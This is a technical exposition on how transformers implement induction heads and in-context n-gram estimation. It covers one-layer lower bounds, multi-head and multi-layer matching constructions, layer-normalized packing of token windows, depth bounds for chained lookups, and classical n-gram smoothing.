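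Other models may well find the previous position differently. In *Sparse attention 4*, a toy model cannot learn the previous-token task without positional embeddings. With them, training moves the vector for the previous position to the opposite side from the others, and the attention weights favor vectors on opposite sides. In GPT-2 small, even the first half of the "two-layer" circuit extends over several blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models, but still based on retrieving tokens by matching repeated text.

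### Why one layer is not enough

Compare two texts that differ only in the order of "lamp" and "moss":

- "lamp seven moss kite lamp", where the next token should be "seven"
- "moss seven lamp kite lamp", where the next token should be "kite"

The final "lamp" produces the same query in both texts. The keys for "seven" and "kite" are also the same, because a one-layer model computes each key only from the token and its position, and both words stay in the same positions. The ratio of attention on "seven" to attention on "kite" is therefore the same in both texts, although the right answer is different.

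A single layer could still perform induction by using many heads to copy the whole text to the final position, with each token in its own slot, and leaving the comparison to the MLP. But this layer, like any single-layer design for the task, would have to grow with the text. That follows from the lower bound mentioned earlier, which Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*.

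The proof uses the transformer to send a message. Alice has a list of r bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his number, and Bob must name the bit. The message needs at least r bits, because with fewer, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them if his number picked out a place where they differ.

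Now suppose a one-layer transformer can solve the induction task. Alice and Bob build a sequence in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits. Bob writes "?" before the bit he needs and 0 before all the others, and a final "?" ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob needs the third, the sequence is

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The token after the earlier "?" is exactly the bit that Bob needs, so the transformer's output at the final "?" gives him the answer.

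Bob can compute this output with very little help. A head's output is a weighted average, so it splits into a part from Alice's positions and a part from Bob's. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her own values, which is a vector of m numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob adds his part and does everything else himself, including the MLP. If there are h heads and each number has p bits of precision, Alice's message takes at most C·h·m·p bits for some constant C. It needs at least r bits, and the sequence has n = 2r + 1 tokens, so

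$$h\,m\,p\;\ge\;\frac{r}{C}=\frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to log n. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20.

The argument works because Alice can compute the weights of her own bits. In a one-layer model, the score of a bit does not depend on the symbol before it, which belongs to Bob. With a second layer, the score can depend on that symbol, so the proof does not extend to deeper models.

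### A bound with explicit numbers

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar result without an unspecified constant. It concerns a one-layer transformer, with an MLP and layer normalization, that computes in-context trigram probabilities over the symbols 0, 1 and 2 to within 1/(3T). (They call this a "conditional 3-gram", but the proof conditions on two tokens, so k = 2.) Such a model must satisfy

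$$2pH+dp+2\;\ge\;\frac{T}{3}$$

where T is the sequence length, H the number of heads, d the embedding dimension and p the number of bits for each coordinate and attention score.

In this proof, Alice and Bob each have a set, written as a string of bits, and must find out whether the sets overlap. They build a sequence of triples, each with a 2, a bit from Alice and a bit from Bob, and end it with 2, 1. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has 0, 1, 1, the sequence is

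2 1 0, 2 0 1, 2 1 1, 2 1

The pair "2 1" occurred twice before, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the estimated probability of 1 is 1/2. In general, this probability is the share of Alice's set that also belongs to Bob's. (The paper mistakenly divides by the size of Bob's set, but this does not affect the argument.) The probability is zero only if the sets have no elements in common, so an accurate enough estimate shows whether they do.

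The terms of the bound correspond to the messages. Alice sends her total attention weight for each head, which takes pH bits. Bob returns the overall totals, which takes another pH bits. Alice then adds up the contributions of all her heads and sends them as one vector of d numbers, which takes dp bits. Sending the answer takes one more bit. By a classical theorem, the total number of bits must be at least the number of triples, T/3 − 1, and rearranging gives the formula. Because Alice combines the heads before sending the vector, the bound involves a sum of heads and dimensions, whereas the induction bound involves their product.

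For a layer the size of one in GPT-2 small, with H = 12, d = 768 and p = 16, the left side is 384 + 12,288 + 2 = 12,674. The bound therefore excludes exact in-context trigrams only for sequences longer than 38,022 tokens. For a million tokens, the same 12 heads and 16 bits would require at least 20,810 dimensions. At GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, the bound rules out nothing, so it cannot by itself explain why small one-layer models fail to develop induction heads. The simpler argument about "seven" and "kite" comes closer to explaining this, since it shows that a single layer has no efficient way to make the match.

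### Letting keys include the previous token

Both proofs assume that each key depends on one token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested what happens without that restriction. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key just before it:

$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "seven" is the original key of "lamp", and one layer is enough for induction.

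The researchers measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th, so the score is higher when the model gains more from the extra context. Ordinary one-layer models gained little, but one-layer models with mixed keys did develop in-context learning. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training with mixed keys than without them. This supports the idea that lack of access to the previous token had been the obstacle, at least in small models.

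The experiment followed up on a pattern in ordinary training. Across dozens of models with at least two layers, the in-context learning score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the typical probability of the correct token about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads appeared in the same period. Olsson and colleagues identified them by testing on repeated random tokens whether a head attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's probability.

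Individual predictions changed as induction would suggest. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Still, other abilities could have developed at the same time, and except in a few runs on different data, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order.

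### Removing heads, and the weaker case for large models

Removing heads from trained models gives more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, one head at a time, over the course of training. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, which measures how much better a model predicts later tokens than early ones. The score can rise when removing a head damages ordinary prediction, because early tokens become harder to predict and context has more room to help with later ones.

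They rated their strongest evidence for each claim as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

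Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, because a complete set of tests would have taken a great deal of compute. The score rose abruptly in those models too, but that is weak evidence about the finished models, because the mechanism behind the score could have changed later in training even though the score stayed near 0.4. The mixed-key experiment also had less effect in larger models.

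For large models, they therefore added examples of what single induction heads can do. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one head matched words across English, French and German, attending to the word in an earlier sentence that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another head was tested on invented lines such as "April fish", each with a number that depended on the categories of its words. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, even when a line of another type shared a word with the current one.

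Both heads also attended to the right places in repeated random text, with matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94. But the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. Olsson and colleagues suggest that later layers process the translation head's output further. If so, the head finds the right place in the earlier text but does not produce the translated word on its own.

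## Matching k tokens with attention alone: more heads or more layers

The two-layer induction circuit compares one token with one other. If a prediction depends on k preceding tokens, the model needs k such comparisons at every candidate position, and a position that matches six of seven tokens has to score lower than one that matches all seven. Rajaraman and colleagues give two ways for an attention-only transformer to collect the two windows of tokens it has to compare. It can use many heads in one layer, or one head in each of several layers.

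Take k = 7 and a text of 23 letters, each of them a token:

*A B C D E F G H Z B C D E F G K A B C D E F G*

The last seven letters are A to G. They occurred once before, followed by "H" at position 8, so the in-context estimate gives "H" a probability of 1. The estimate doesn't count "K" at position 16, because the first of the seven letters before it is "Z" instead of "A", although the other six match.

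### Seven heads in one layer

In the first layer, head 1 attends one place back, head 2 attends two places back, and so on up to head 7. The heads go by distance alone. The positional encoding for a distance of h has a 1 in coordinate h, and head h reads only that coordinate. Each head copies its token into its own slot of the stream:

| Position | Own token | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back | 4 back | 5 back | 6 back | 7 back |
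| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | H | G | F | E | D | C | B | A |
| 16 | K | G | F | E | D | C | B | Z |
| 23 | G | F | E | D | C | B | A | K |

The second layer has a single head. At position 23 its query uses the own token and the six before it, "G F E D C B A". At every candidate position its key uses the seven slots to the right of the own token, which at position 8 also contain "G F E D C B A". This one-slot offset keeps the candidate's own token out of the comparison. The score for attending from the final position T to position i is

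$$\text{score}_{Ti}=\kappa\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[x_{i-j}=x_{T-j+1}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise, and κ sets how strongly each match counts. The comparison for j = 1 is the K-composition of the ordinary induction circuit. In the other six comparisons, both tokens reached their positions through first-layer heads.

"H" gets a score of 7κ, "K" gets 6κ and all other positions get 0. With κ = 1, the softmax gives "H" 72% of the attention and "K" 27%. With κ = 10, "H" gets 99.995%. A long text can contain many near misses, so κ has to grow with the length of the text, and the proof lets it grow without limit. Attention is then split equally among the full matches, which gives the in-context estimate. Rajaraman and colleagues add that a precision proportional to log T bits is enough to keep the error proportional to 1/T.

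D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, write out the same circuit and find it in trained models, using Markov chains with k = 2 and five symbols. One first-layer head learned to copy from one position back and the other from two. In models whose weights were simple enough to read directly, the second layer's query-key matrix paired the slots with the expected offset. A standard two-layer transformer with an MLP and layer normalization learned to split the copying between heads in the same way.

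### One head per layer

A single head can copy everything that another position has already gathered, so depth can replace most of the heads. In layer 1, every position takes in the token one place back. In layer 2, it takes in the two-token record from two places back, and in layer 3 the four-token record from four places back. For k = 7, the streams develop as follows:

| | Position 8 | Position 23 |
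| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | H | G |
| After layer 1 | H G | G F |
| After layer 2 | H G F E | G F E D |
| After layer 3 | H G F E D C B A | G F E D C B A K |

In layer 3, for example, the head at position 23 reads position 19, which by then holds "C B A K". Layer 4 compares the windows as the second layer of the seven-head model does. The relay that Svete and Cotterell use for stored n-grams also has one head per layer, but it gains only one token per layer because each head passes on a single slot.

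In the actual construction, each gathering head splits its attention equally between its own position and the more distant position. The value matrix doubles the result to undo the averaging and writes it to new slots. After layer 1, position 23 holds the vector for "G" in one slot and the sum of "G" and "F" in the next. Subtracting the first from the second recovers "F". Later layers add longer sums of the same kind. The subtractions are linear, so the last layer can include all of them in its query, key and value matrices, without an MLP.

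Using more layers here reduces the number of heads but barely changes the size of the residual stream. With S symbols and k = 7, the two-layer model uses 9S + 8 dimensions, and the deeper model, which has one head per layer, uses 9S + 4. Both need eight slots for the window and one for the output, so they differ only in the number of coordinates for positions. The two-layer model needs eight heads in total and the deeper one needs four. This gap grows quickly with k, and at k = 1,023 the two models need 1,024 and 11 heads.

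### Counting the matching layer

These totals include a layer that is missing from the published count. Rajaraman and colleagues state that one head per layer and ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. For k = 7 this gives three layers, but the stream finishes collecting the window only after layer 3. For k = 1 it gives one layer, but their own theorem for that case uses two, and a single layer with one head can't determine which token came before a candidate.

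The miscount comes from the last step of the appendix proof. The general step correctly gives a window of $2^\ell$ tokens after ℓ layers, but the last step describes the input to the final layer as holding the whole window, even though that input has passed through one layer too few. With three layers and k = 7, layer 3 would have to compare seven tokens while its input held only four. Elsewhere, the paper puts the matching in the layer after the gathering is complete. The version that Rajaraman and colleagues published at NeurIPS still has the lower count in its summary table, theorem and appendix.

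The mechanism they describe takes ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ layers to gather the window and one more to match it:

$$L=1+\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$$

This gives two layers for k = 1, three for k = 2 or 3, four for k = 4 to 7, and five for k = 8 to 15. The correction adds one layer at every k, so depth still grows only logarithmically with the window length.

### How few heads and layers can work

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It applies to attention-only transformers in which all layers before the last attend by position alone. Let $H_\ell$ be the number of heads in layer ℓ. The last of L layers cannot contain an order-k induction head if

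$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(H_\ell+1)\;\le\;k-2$$

The product $(H_1+1)(H_2+1)$ measures how much separate information about earlier tokens a position can hold. Suppose there are only two symbols, represented by +1 and −1. After the first layer, a position has its own number and one weighted sum from each head, or $H_1+1$ numbers. Each second-layer head averages these sets of numbers across positions and contributes $H_1+1$ new ones, which brings the total to $(H_1+1)(H_2+1)$. The multiplication is easy to see in the simplified transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues analyze. These append each head's output to the stream instead of adding it, so a layer with $H$ heads makes the stream $H+1$ times as wide.

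A head can encode a window of three symbols, each + or −, as a single number, but attention can't reliably find matching windows by multiplying these numbers. If the head's weights are in the proportion 9, 3 and 1, each of the eight possible windows has a different sum, such as 13 for + + +, 7 for + − + and −13 for − − −. Suppose the last three symbols are + − +, and the model multiplies the sum at the final position by the sum at each candidate. A candidate preceded by + − + scores 7 × 7 = 49, but one preceded by + + + scores 7 × 13 = 91, so the wrong candidate gets more attention.

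A different query would not solve this. If each candidate is represented by only one number, its score is a straight-line function of that number. The highest score then always goes to 13 or −13 unless all the scores are equal, so no query can give one of the other six windows the highest score on its own.

The general proof uses the same geometry, but it varies the last k tokens and keeps the candidate's window fixed. Each possible window is a point whose coordinates are the available numbers. If there are too few coordinates, either two windows land on the same point, or some window lies between others and a linear score can't single it out. Layer normalization is not linear, and models that include it can match k tokens for any k with a fixed number of layers.

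For k = 7, the bound rules out every design in which the product is 5 or less:

| Heads in each layer before the last | Product of (heads + 1) | Can the last layer match seven tokens? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | no |
| 5 or 6 | 6 or 7 | not settled by the theorem |
| 7 | 8 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 4 | no |
| 1, 2 | 6 | not settled by the theorem |
| 2, 2 | 9 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 | yes |

A model with three layers of one head each has a product of 2 × 2 = 4, so the theorem contradicts the published layer count at k = 7. The construction with two heads in each of two gathering layers follows from the same idea, though it is not in the paper. The first layer collects the tokens one and two places back, which gives a window of three. The second collects the records from three and six places back, which extends the window to nine. With the matching head, this design uses three layers and five heads.

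With one head per layer, the bound and the corrected construction agree at k = 7, where four layers are necessary and sufficient. For k ≥ 3, they differ by at most one layer. With only two layers, the number of heads has to grow linearly with k. The bound requires at least k − 2 heads in the first layer, and the construction uses k.

### Whether early heads really ignore content

The bound depends on the assumption that heads before the last layer attend to positions regardless of the tokens there. Trained models support this assumption well for k = 1. Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on an order-1 chain and averaged its first-layer attention over 100 sequences of 128 symbols. Almost every position attended to the one just before it, and the pattern varied little between sequences. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports another two-layer model whose first-layer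 head always attends to the previous token.

The evidence is weaker for longer windows. Rajaraman and colleagues also trained models with two first-layer heads for k = 2 and three for k = 3. Some of these heads changed their attention with the input, and none came close to copying only the token at one fixed distance. At the tenth position, none of the five heads gave any position much more than 40% of its attention on average. The researchers think the models needed more training, because the weights can keep changing after the loss appears to have settled. They expect the bound to hold approximately when attention depends only slightly on content, but have not proved this.

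Longer training may well explain part of the difference. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their models with sharply separated heads for a million steps, while Rajaraman and colleagues trained theirs for at most 25,000. However, the longer-trained models also had a separate learned attention score for every distance, which probably made such heads easier to learn.

A head can also attend by position to several tokens at once. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, a model with one head per layer trained on order-3 chains spreads its first-layer attention over the three preceding positions, with more weight on the more distant ones. This pattern fits the assumption, which only requires that the attention weights not depend on the tokens. But the model has MLPs and layer normalization, so the bound does not apply to it.

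Even where the assumption holds, the bound applies only to order-k induction heads, and a model might compute the in-context estimate without one. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge this, although all their constructions use such a head. To avoid the bound, an attention-only model would need a substantially different mechanism, such as early heads that select positions by content.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much accuracy a smaller model loses. It guarantees only that matching fails for at least one window, which could be rare in the data. A model too small to match the full window can still use part of it. For example, in a model with three layers of one head each, the first two layers gather four tokens, so the third can match the last three tokens exactly and predict from those.

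## Packing k tokens into one vector: three layers, then two

Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with MLPs, layer normalization and one head per layer, and some did better than the attention-only theory allows. After long enough training on random order-k Markov chains, two-layer models came close to the best possible loss for k as large as 4, and three-layer models did so for k = 8, the longest window tested. If the early heads of an attention-only model attend by position alone, two single-head layers can't match four tokens, and three can't match six. Edelman and colleagues had also reported that their single-head models did no better than bigrams.

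The attention-only constructions store each token of the window in its own slot, or at least in a form from which a linear step can recover it. Rajaraman and colleagues found that a model with layer normalization can instead use one head to add all k tokens into a single vector, and a later layer to compare two such vectors directly.

### Weights that triple with distance

Suppose the head at position n attends only to the k positions before it, and its weights triple with every step back. If $e_x$ is the one-hot vector of token x, the head's output is

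$$v_n=\frac{3\,e_{x_{n-1}}+9\,e_{x_{n-2}}+\dots+3^k e_{x_{n-k}}}{3+9+\dots+3^k}$$

For k = 3, the weights are 3/39, 9/39 and 27/39. The head needs only positional information to produce them. Its score rises by log 3, or about 1.10, for each step back, and the softmax turns every such rise into a factor of 3. A large constant added to these k scores keeps all other positions out of the average. (The written proof by Rajaraman and colleagues multiplies the scores by the constant instead, which would push all the attention onto the farthest token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* adds it.)

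Suppose a text has only two symbols, and the last three tokens before some position are A, B, B, with the oldest first. The sum then has 27/39 under A and 12/39 under B. Using each of 3, 9 and 27 at most once, the only way to make 12 is 3 + 9, so B must have been one and two places back, and A three places back. This works for any window because two different sets of powers of three never have the same total. Powers of two would also work, and Rajaraman and colleagues use them in their informal explanation, but they use powers of three in the full proof.

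### Why the sums need the same length

The next step is to find earlier positions whose window has the same sum. Attention compares vectors by their dot product, and a dot product is not a test of equality. If the final window is A B B, the eight possible windows before a candidate compare with it as follows:

| Window before the candidate | Entries for A and B (in 39ths) | Dot product | Dot product after scaling both to length 1 |
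| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A A A | 39, 0 | 0.69 | 0.914 |
| A A B | 36, 3 | 0.66 | 0.944 |
| A B A | 30, 9 | 0.60 | 0.992 |
| **A B B** | 27, 12 | 0.57 | 1 |
| B A A | 12, 27 | 0.43 | 0.742 |
| B A B | 9, 30 | 0.40 | 0.652 |
| B B A | 3, 36 | 0.34 | 0.481 |
| B B B | 0, 39 | 0.31 | 0.406 |

The plain dot product ranks the exact match only fourth. A A A comes first because its weight is all on one symbol, which makes the vector longer. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this advantage. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

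$$a\cdot b=1-\tfrac12\lVert a-b\rVert^2$$

so the dot product reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the two are equal. The scaling can't make two different windows look the same, either. The entries of each sum add up to 1, so two different sums never point in the same direction.

Layer normalization can do this scaling, although it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation instead of dividing by the length. To account for this difference, the proof stores every vector together with its negative. For A B B, the stored entries are 27/39, 12/39, −27/39 and −12/39. Their mean is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and their standard deviation is proportional to the length of the original vector. The MLP also has to copy out the window sum first, so that layer normalization scales it separately from the rest of the stream. Rajaraman and colleagues move layer normalization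 to just after the MLP to keep the proof simple, and say the theorem also holds for the usual arrangement.

### Three layers, and why two are enough with a second head

As before, the final position needs a window that includes its own token, and a candidate needs one that leaves its own token out. Write $u_n$ for the sum over the window that ends at position n itself, with weights in the proportion 1, 3, 9 and so on. The construction by Rajaraman and colleagues then works like this:

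- Layer 1 computes $u_n$ at every position and scales it to length 1.
- Layer 2 does the same for $v_n$, the window that ends one step earlier.
- Layer 3 compares the final position's $u_T$ with the $v_i$ of every candidate i, and copies the candidate's own token.

A large enough multiplier on the last layer's scores then gives the in-context estimate, as in the attention-only designs. Each layer has one head. The residual stream has 6S + 3 dimensions for S symbols, regardless of k, whereas the two-layer attention-only design with k heads needs (k + 2)S + k + 1.

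Positions near the start of the text need special treatment because their windows are incomplete. If position 2 follows a single A, all of its attention falls on that A, and its sum is the same as for A A A. The construction therefore stores an extra number at each position to show whether the window is complete. For k = 3, this number is 21 after a full window and at most 7.5 after a shorter one. The papers give a slightly different formula, but only the order of the values matters. Layer 3 multiplies the numbers of the two positions and adds the product to the score, so complete windows always score higher than incomplete ones.

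Layer 2 doesn't use layer 1's output. The heads in both layers read the original tokens and set their attention weights by position, so they can run in parallel in a single layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers are enough if the first has two heads, one for $u_n$ and one for $v_n$.

### Computing one window from the other

The same paper's main theorem removes the second head as well. The windows behind $u_n$ and $v_n$ have k − 1 tokens in common, so a model that has one sum should be able to work out the other without looking at the text again. Let $C=1+3+\dots+3^{k-1}=(3^k-1)/2$. Then the definitions of the two sums say that

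$$C\,u_n=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}3^i e_{x_{n-i}},\qquad 3C\,v_n=\sum_{i=1}^{k}3^i e_{x_{n-i}}$$

The terms from i = 1 to k − 1 are the same in both. The first sum also has the current token, with weight 1, and the second has the oldest token, with weight $3^k$. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by C gives

$$u_n=3v_n+\frac{e_{x_n}-3^k e_{x_{n-k}}}{C}$$

For example, take k = 3 and the text A B B A, with the final A as the current token. Here C = 13, and $v_n$ has 9/13 under A and 4/13 under B. Multiplying by 3 gives 27/13 and 12/13. Adding the current A and removing 27 parts of the oldest A leaves 1/13 under A and 12/13 under B, which is the correct sum for the window B B A. (The appendix of *What One Cannot, Two Can* divides the term $3v_n$ by C a second time. The construction works once that coefficient is corrected.)

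The residual stream at position n already contains $v_n$ and the current token, but the oldest token is available only as part of the sum. It is easy to recover because its weight, $3^{k-1}/C$, is more than two thirds for every k. The other tokens in the window share less than one third, even if they are all the same symbol. The MLP subtracts a threshold from every entry of $v_n$ and sets negative results to zero, leaving only the oldest token's entry. In the example, the threshold is 4/13, so the entries 9/13 and 4/13 become 5/13 and 0, and layer normalization then scales them to 1 and 0. This step is also why the most distant token gets the largest weight. If the weights grew in the other direction, the MLP could easily isolate only the newest token, which has to stay in the window.

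The name "two-layer" counts only attention layers. Between them, the construction needs three MLPs in a row: one to isolate the oldest token, one to compute and scale $u_n$, and one to scale $v_n$. A second version has two MLPs and applies layer normalization directly to the queries and keys of the second attention layer. A standard transformer with two blocks has only one MLP between its attention layers, so it matches neither version as written.

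One ordinary MLP could in fact do the arithmetic, though the paper does not use this shortcut. For a symbol whose entry in $v_n$ is z, the expression

$$\max(0,\,3z-1)-\max(0,\,3z-2)$$

is 1 if z is above two thirds and 0 if z is below one third. Two hidden units per symbol are therefore enough to identify the oldest token without layer normalization, and the MLP's output matrix can combine the result with $v_n$ and the current token. The model would still have to scale the query and the key to length 1 separately.

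Two attention layers are also the minimum at any reasonable size, because a single layer would have to grow with the length of the text. So for exact matching with one head per layer, the required depth doesn't depend on k. The theorem also shows that attention with MLPs and layer normalization can produce the two-layer result at k = 4, which the three-layer theorem had left unexplained.

### The price is precision

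The packed sums of two different windows can be very close together, but Rajaraman and colleagues prove that they are at least $3^{-k}$ apart after scaling. The gap between the scores is half the square of the distance between the scaled sums, so it can shrink about ninefold with each additional token.

In the table above, the exact match scores 1 and A B A scores 0.992. To give the exact match 99% of the attention against that one competitor, the model has to multiply the scores by about 570. With a separate slot for every token, a factor of 4.6 would do. The difference grows quickly for longer windows. If all tokens in a window are different and a candidate has the wrong token only in the newest place, its score is

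$$1-\frac{8}{9^k-1}$$

For k = 8, the gap is about 0.0000002, and the factor has to be about 25 million. For k = 9, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1, so the near miss gets the same score as a match. With powers of two, this doesn't happen until k = 14. The encoding is least sensitive to the newest token, which is a drawback for natural text, where the most recent words usually matter most.

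Both papers put the requirement at about log T + k bits per parameter, up to a constant factor, to keep the estimate's error proportional to 1/T for a text of T tokens. The attention-only constructions need only about log T. Rajaraman and colleagues add that this should suffice in theory, but their proof does not work out the error. For moderate k, the k extra bits are a small addition, since they replace k heads or log k layers. For a window of a hundred tokens, each parameter would need well over a hundred bits, far more than the 16 or 32 that models normally use.

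These numbers make it unlikely that the trained three-layer models at k = 8 followed the construction exactly. Low loss on random sequences only requires good predictions on average, which a model can make while failing to distinguish some windows that rarely compete. The clearest sign of packing in a trained model comes from the order-3 model in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, whose first layer weights tokens by distance and whose second layer attends roughly where an order-3 induction head should. The attention maps do not show whether the MLP between these two layers isolates and subtracts the oldest token.

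### What the learning proof covers

*What One Cannot, Two Can* also proves that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps, can find an induction head. The proof covers only k = 1 and a much simplified model. Training adjusts one number for each distance in the first layer and a single multiplier for the scores in the second. The researchers set everything else by hand, including the value matrices and the form of the second layer's comparison. They also assume that the MLP always outputs the correct $u_n$.

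Training takes place in two stages. In the first, only the distance numbers change, without layer normalization. In the second, these numbers stay fixed, layer normalization returns, and only the multiplier changes. Under some conditions on the Markov chains, such as every transition having a positive probability, the loss ends up within a constant multiple of

$$\frac{\log(T+1)}{(T+1)^{c\gamma}}$$

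of the best possible value, where c and γ are positive constants. The difference goes to zero as the sequences get longer.

For k = 1, $u_n$ is the current token and $v_n$ the previous one. There is nothing to pack and no oldest token to separate from the others, so the assumption about the MLP is harmless. For larger k, it would presuppose the step that makes two layers possible. The researchers leave learning longer windows as an open problem, and their experiments are the only evidence that training succeeds for them.

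### Chains of lookups still need depth

A window of any length fits into one step because the model knows in advance where its tokens are: one place back, two places back, and so on. In a chain of lookups, each result determines where to look next. Consider the text

*c e b c a b f a*

The final "a" has an earlier occurrence, followed by "b". Before that "b" is another "b", followed by "c", and before that "c" is another "c", followed by "e". After three lookups the answer is "e". A head can't collect "b", "c" and "e" by distance, because changing one early token could change which positions the lookups visit. Packing more tokens into each vector doesn't solve this.

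*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* calls this task k-hop induction, where k is the number of lookups (written h here to distinguish it from the window length). It proves that ⌊log₂ h⌋ + 2 layers with one head each are enough, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is two layers for an ordinary induction head, four for a chain of four lookups and six for a chain of sixteen. The depth grows with the number of lookups, but slowly, because of the doubling described earlier.

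The matching lower bound depends on an unproven conjecture about networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds, where each machine has much less memory than the size of the input. Such a network can simulate a transformer of limited width in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth, so a task that takes many rounds also takes many layers. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that the number of rounds needed to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points grows at least in proportion to log N. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) still treats the conjecture as open and describes how hard it is to prove, without such an assumption, that the number of rounds has to grow at all. If someone found a faster way to distinguish the rings, this argument for the depth bound would fail, but the construction with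 ⌊log₂ h⌋ + 2 layers would remain valid. The conjecture concerns growth with N, so it does not determine the exact depth needed for a short chain, such as one with four lookups.

Function composition is a closely related task. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, use prompts that list facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor" and then ask for the profession of John's mother. Their result for a single layer needs no conjecture. If each of the two functions has n possible inputs, a layer with H heads of dimension d and p bits of precision must make mistakes whenever

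$$n\log_2 n>H(d+1)p$$

With 12 heads of dimension 64 and 16 bits, this happens from about 1,220 people onward.

For deeper transformers, Peng and colleagues rely on conjectures instead. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can be simulated with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the prompt length. One of their tasks is to decide whether any sequence of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. A fixed-depth transformer can't solve this for arbitrarily long prompts unless L = NL, which would mean that guessing gives no extra power to a computer with logarithmic memory. Most complexity theorists believe that L and NL differ, but Peng and colleagues assume this without proof.

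*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* proves a lower bound for transformers with many layers without relying on any conjecture. The task is to apply L functions in order. Each function after the first takes the previous result and a value from a query at the end of the prompt. A small transformer with L + 1 layers can do this, but a transformer with L layers needs $Hdp$ greater than $n^{1/2^{4L}}$, where n is now the prompt length in tokens.

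The additional values prevent the shortcut that works for simple chains. In a simple chain, earlier positions can combine two steps before the search reaches them. Here, they would need values that appear only at the end, which the causal mask hides from them. Without the mask, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. The proof therefore depends on the mask and does not carry over to plain chains of lookups, where every position can combine steps without the query.

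The size condition also makes this bound very weak for real models. With two layers and a million tokens, the threshold for $Hdp$ is about 1.06, which any transformer exceeds. For two layers with 12 heads of dimension 64 and 16 bits, the theorem applies only to prompts of more than $10^{1000}$ tokens.

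## Induction heads that combine long and short matches

The circuits described so far use a match strength κ so large that nearly all attention goes to exact matches. But exact-match counts often predict poorly. In the seven-letter example, they gave "H" a probability of 1 from a single earlier match, which is too little evidence for certainty.

The problem gets worse quickly as k grows. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, illustrates this with the works of Shakespeare, which contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them different. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which are missing from the works. Only six different words follow "It cannot be", so exact counting gives every other word a probability of zero after that phrase. If a new text has one of those other words there, the whole text gets a probability of zero.

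A transformer that counts within its own context has far less data than that. With five symbols and k = 2, there are 25 possible windows, and a 32-symbol sequence contains each about once on average.

### Smoothing before transformers

Speech recognition researchers had the same problem with stored n-grams, and their remedies are called smoothing. The simplest adds a pseudo-count, an imaginary observation, to every possible continuation. Adding one to each count is optimal for random Markov chains whose tables are all equally likely, but it works badly on text. In the restaurant corpus, it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because the 1,446 imaginary observations, one for each word in the vocabulary, outnumber the real ones.

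Chen and Goodman (1996), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, point out another flaw. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the corpus, pseudo-counts make the two equally likely, although "the" is a much more common word. Jelinek–Mercer interpolation corrects this by mixing estimates from windows of different lengths. For a bigram model, it takes

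$$P(w\mid v)=\lambda\,\hat P_1(w\mid v)+(1-\lambda)\,\hat P_0(w)$$

where $\hat P_1$ counts what followed the word v and $\hat P_0$ is the overall frequency of w. Longer windows add more terms. Researchers choose λ to fit a separate piece of text, since the original corpus would always favor the longest window.

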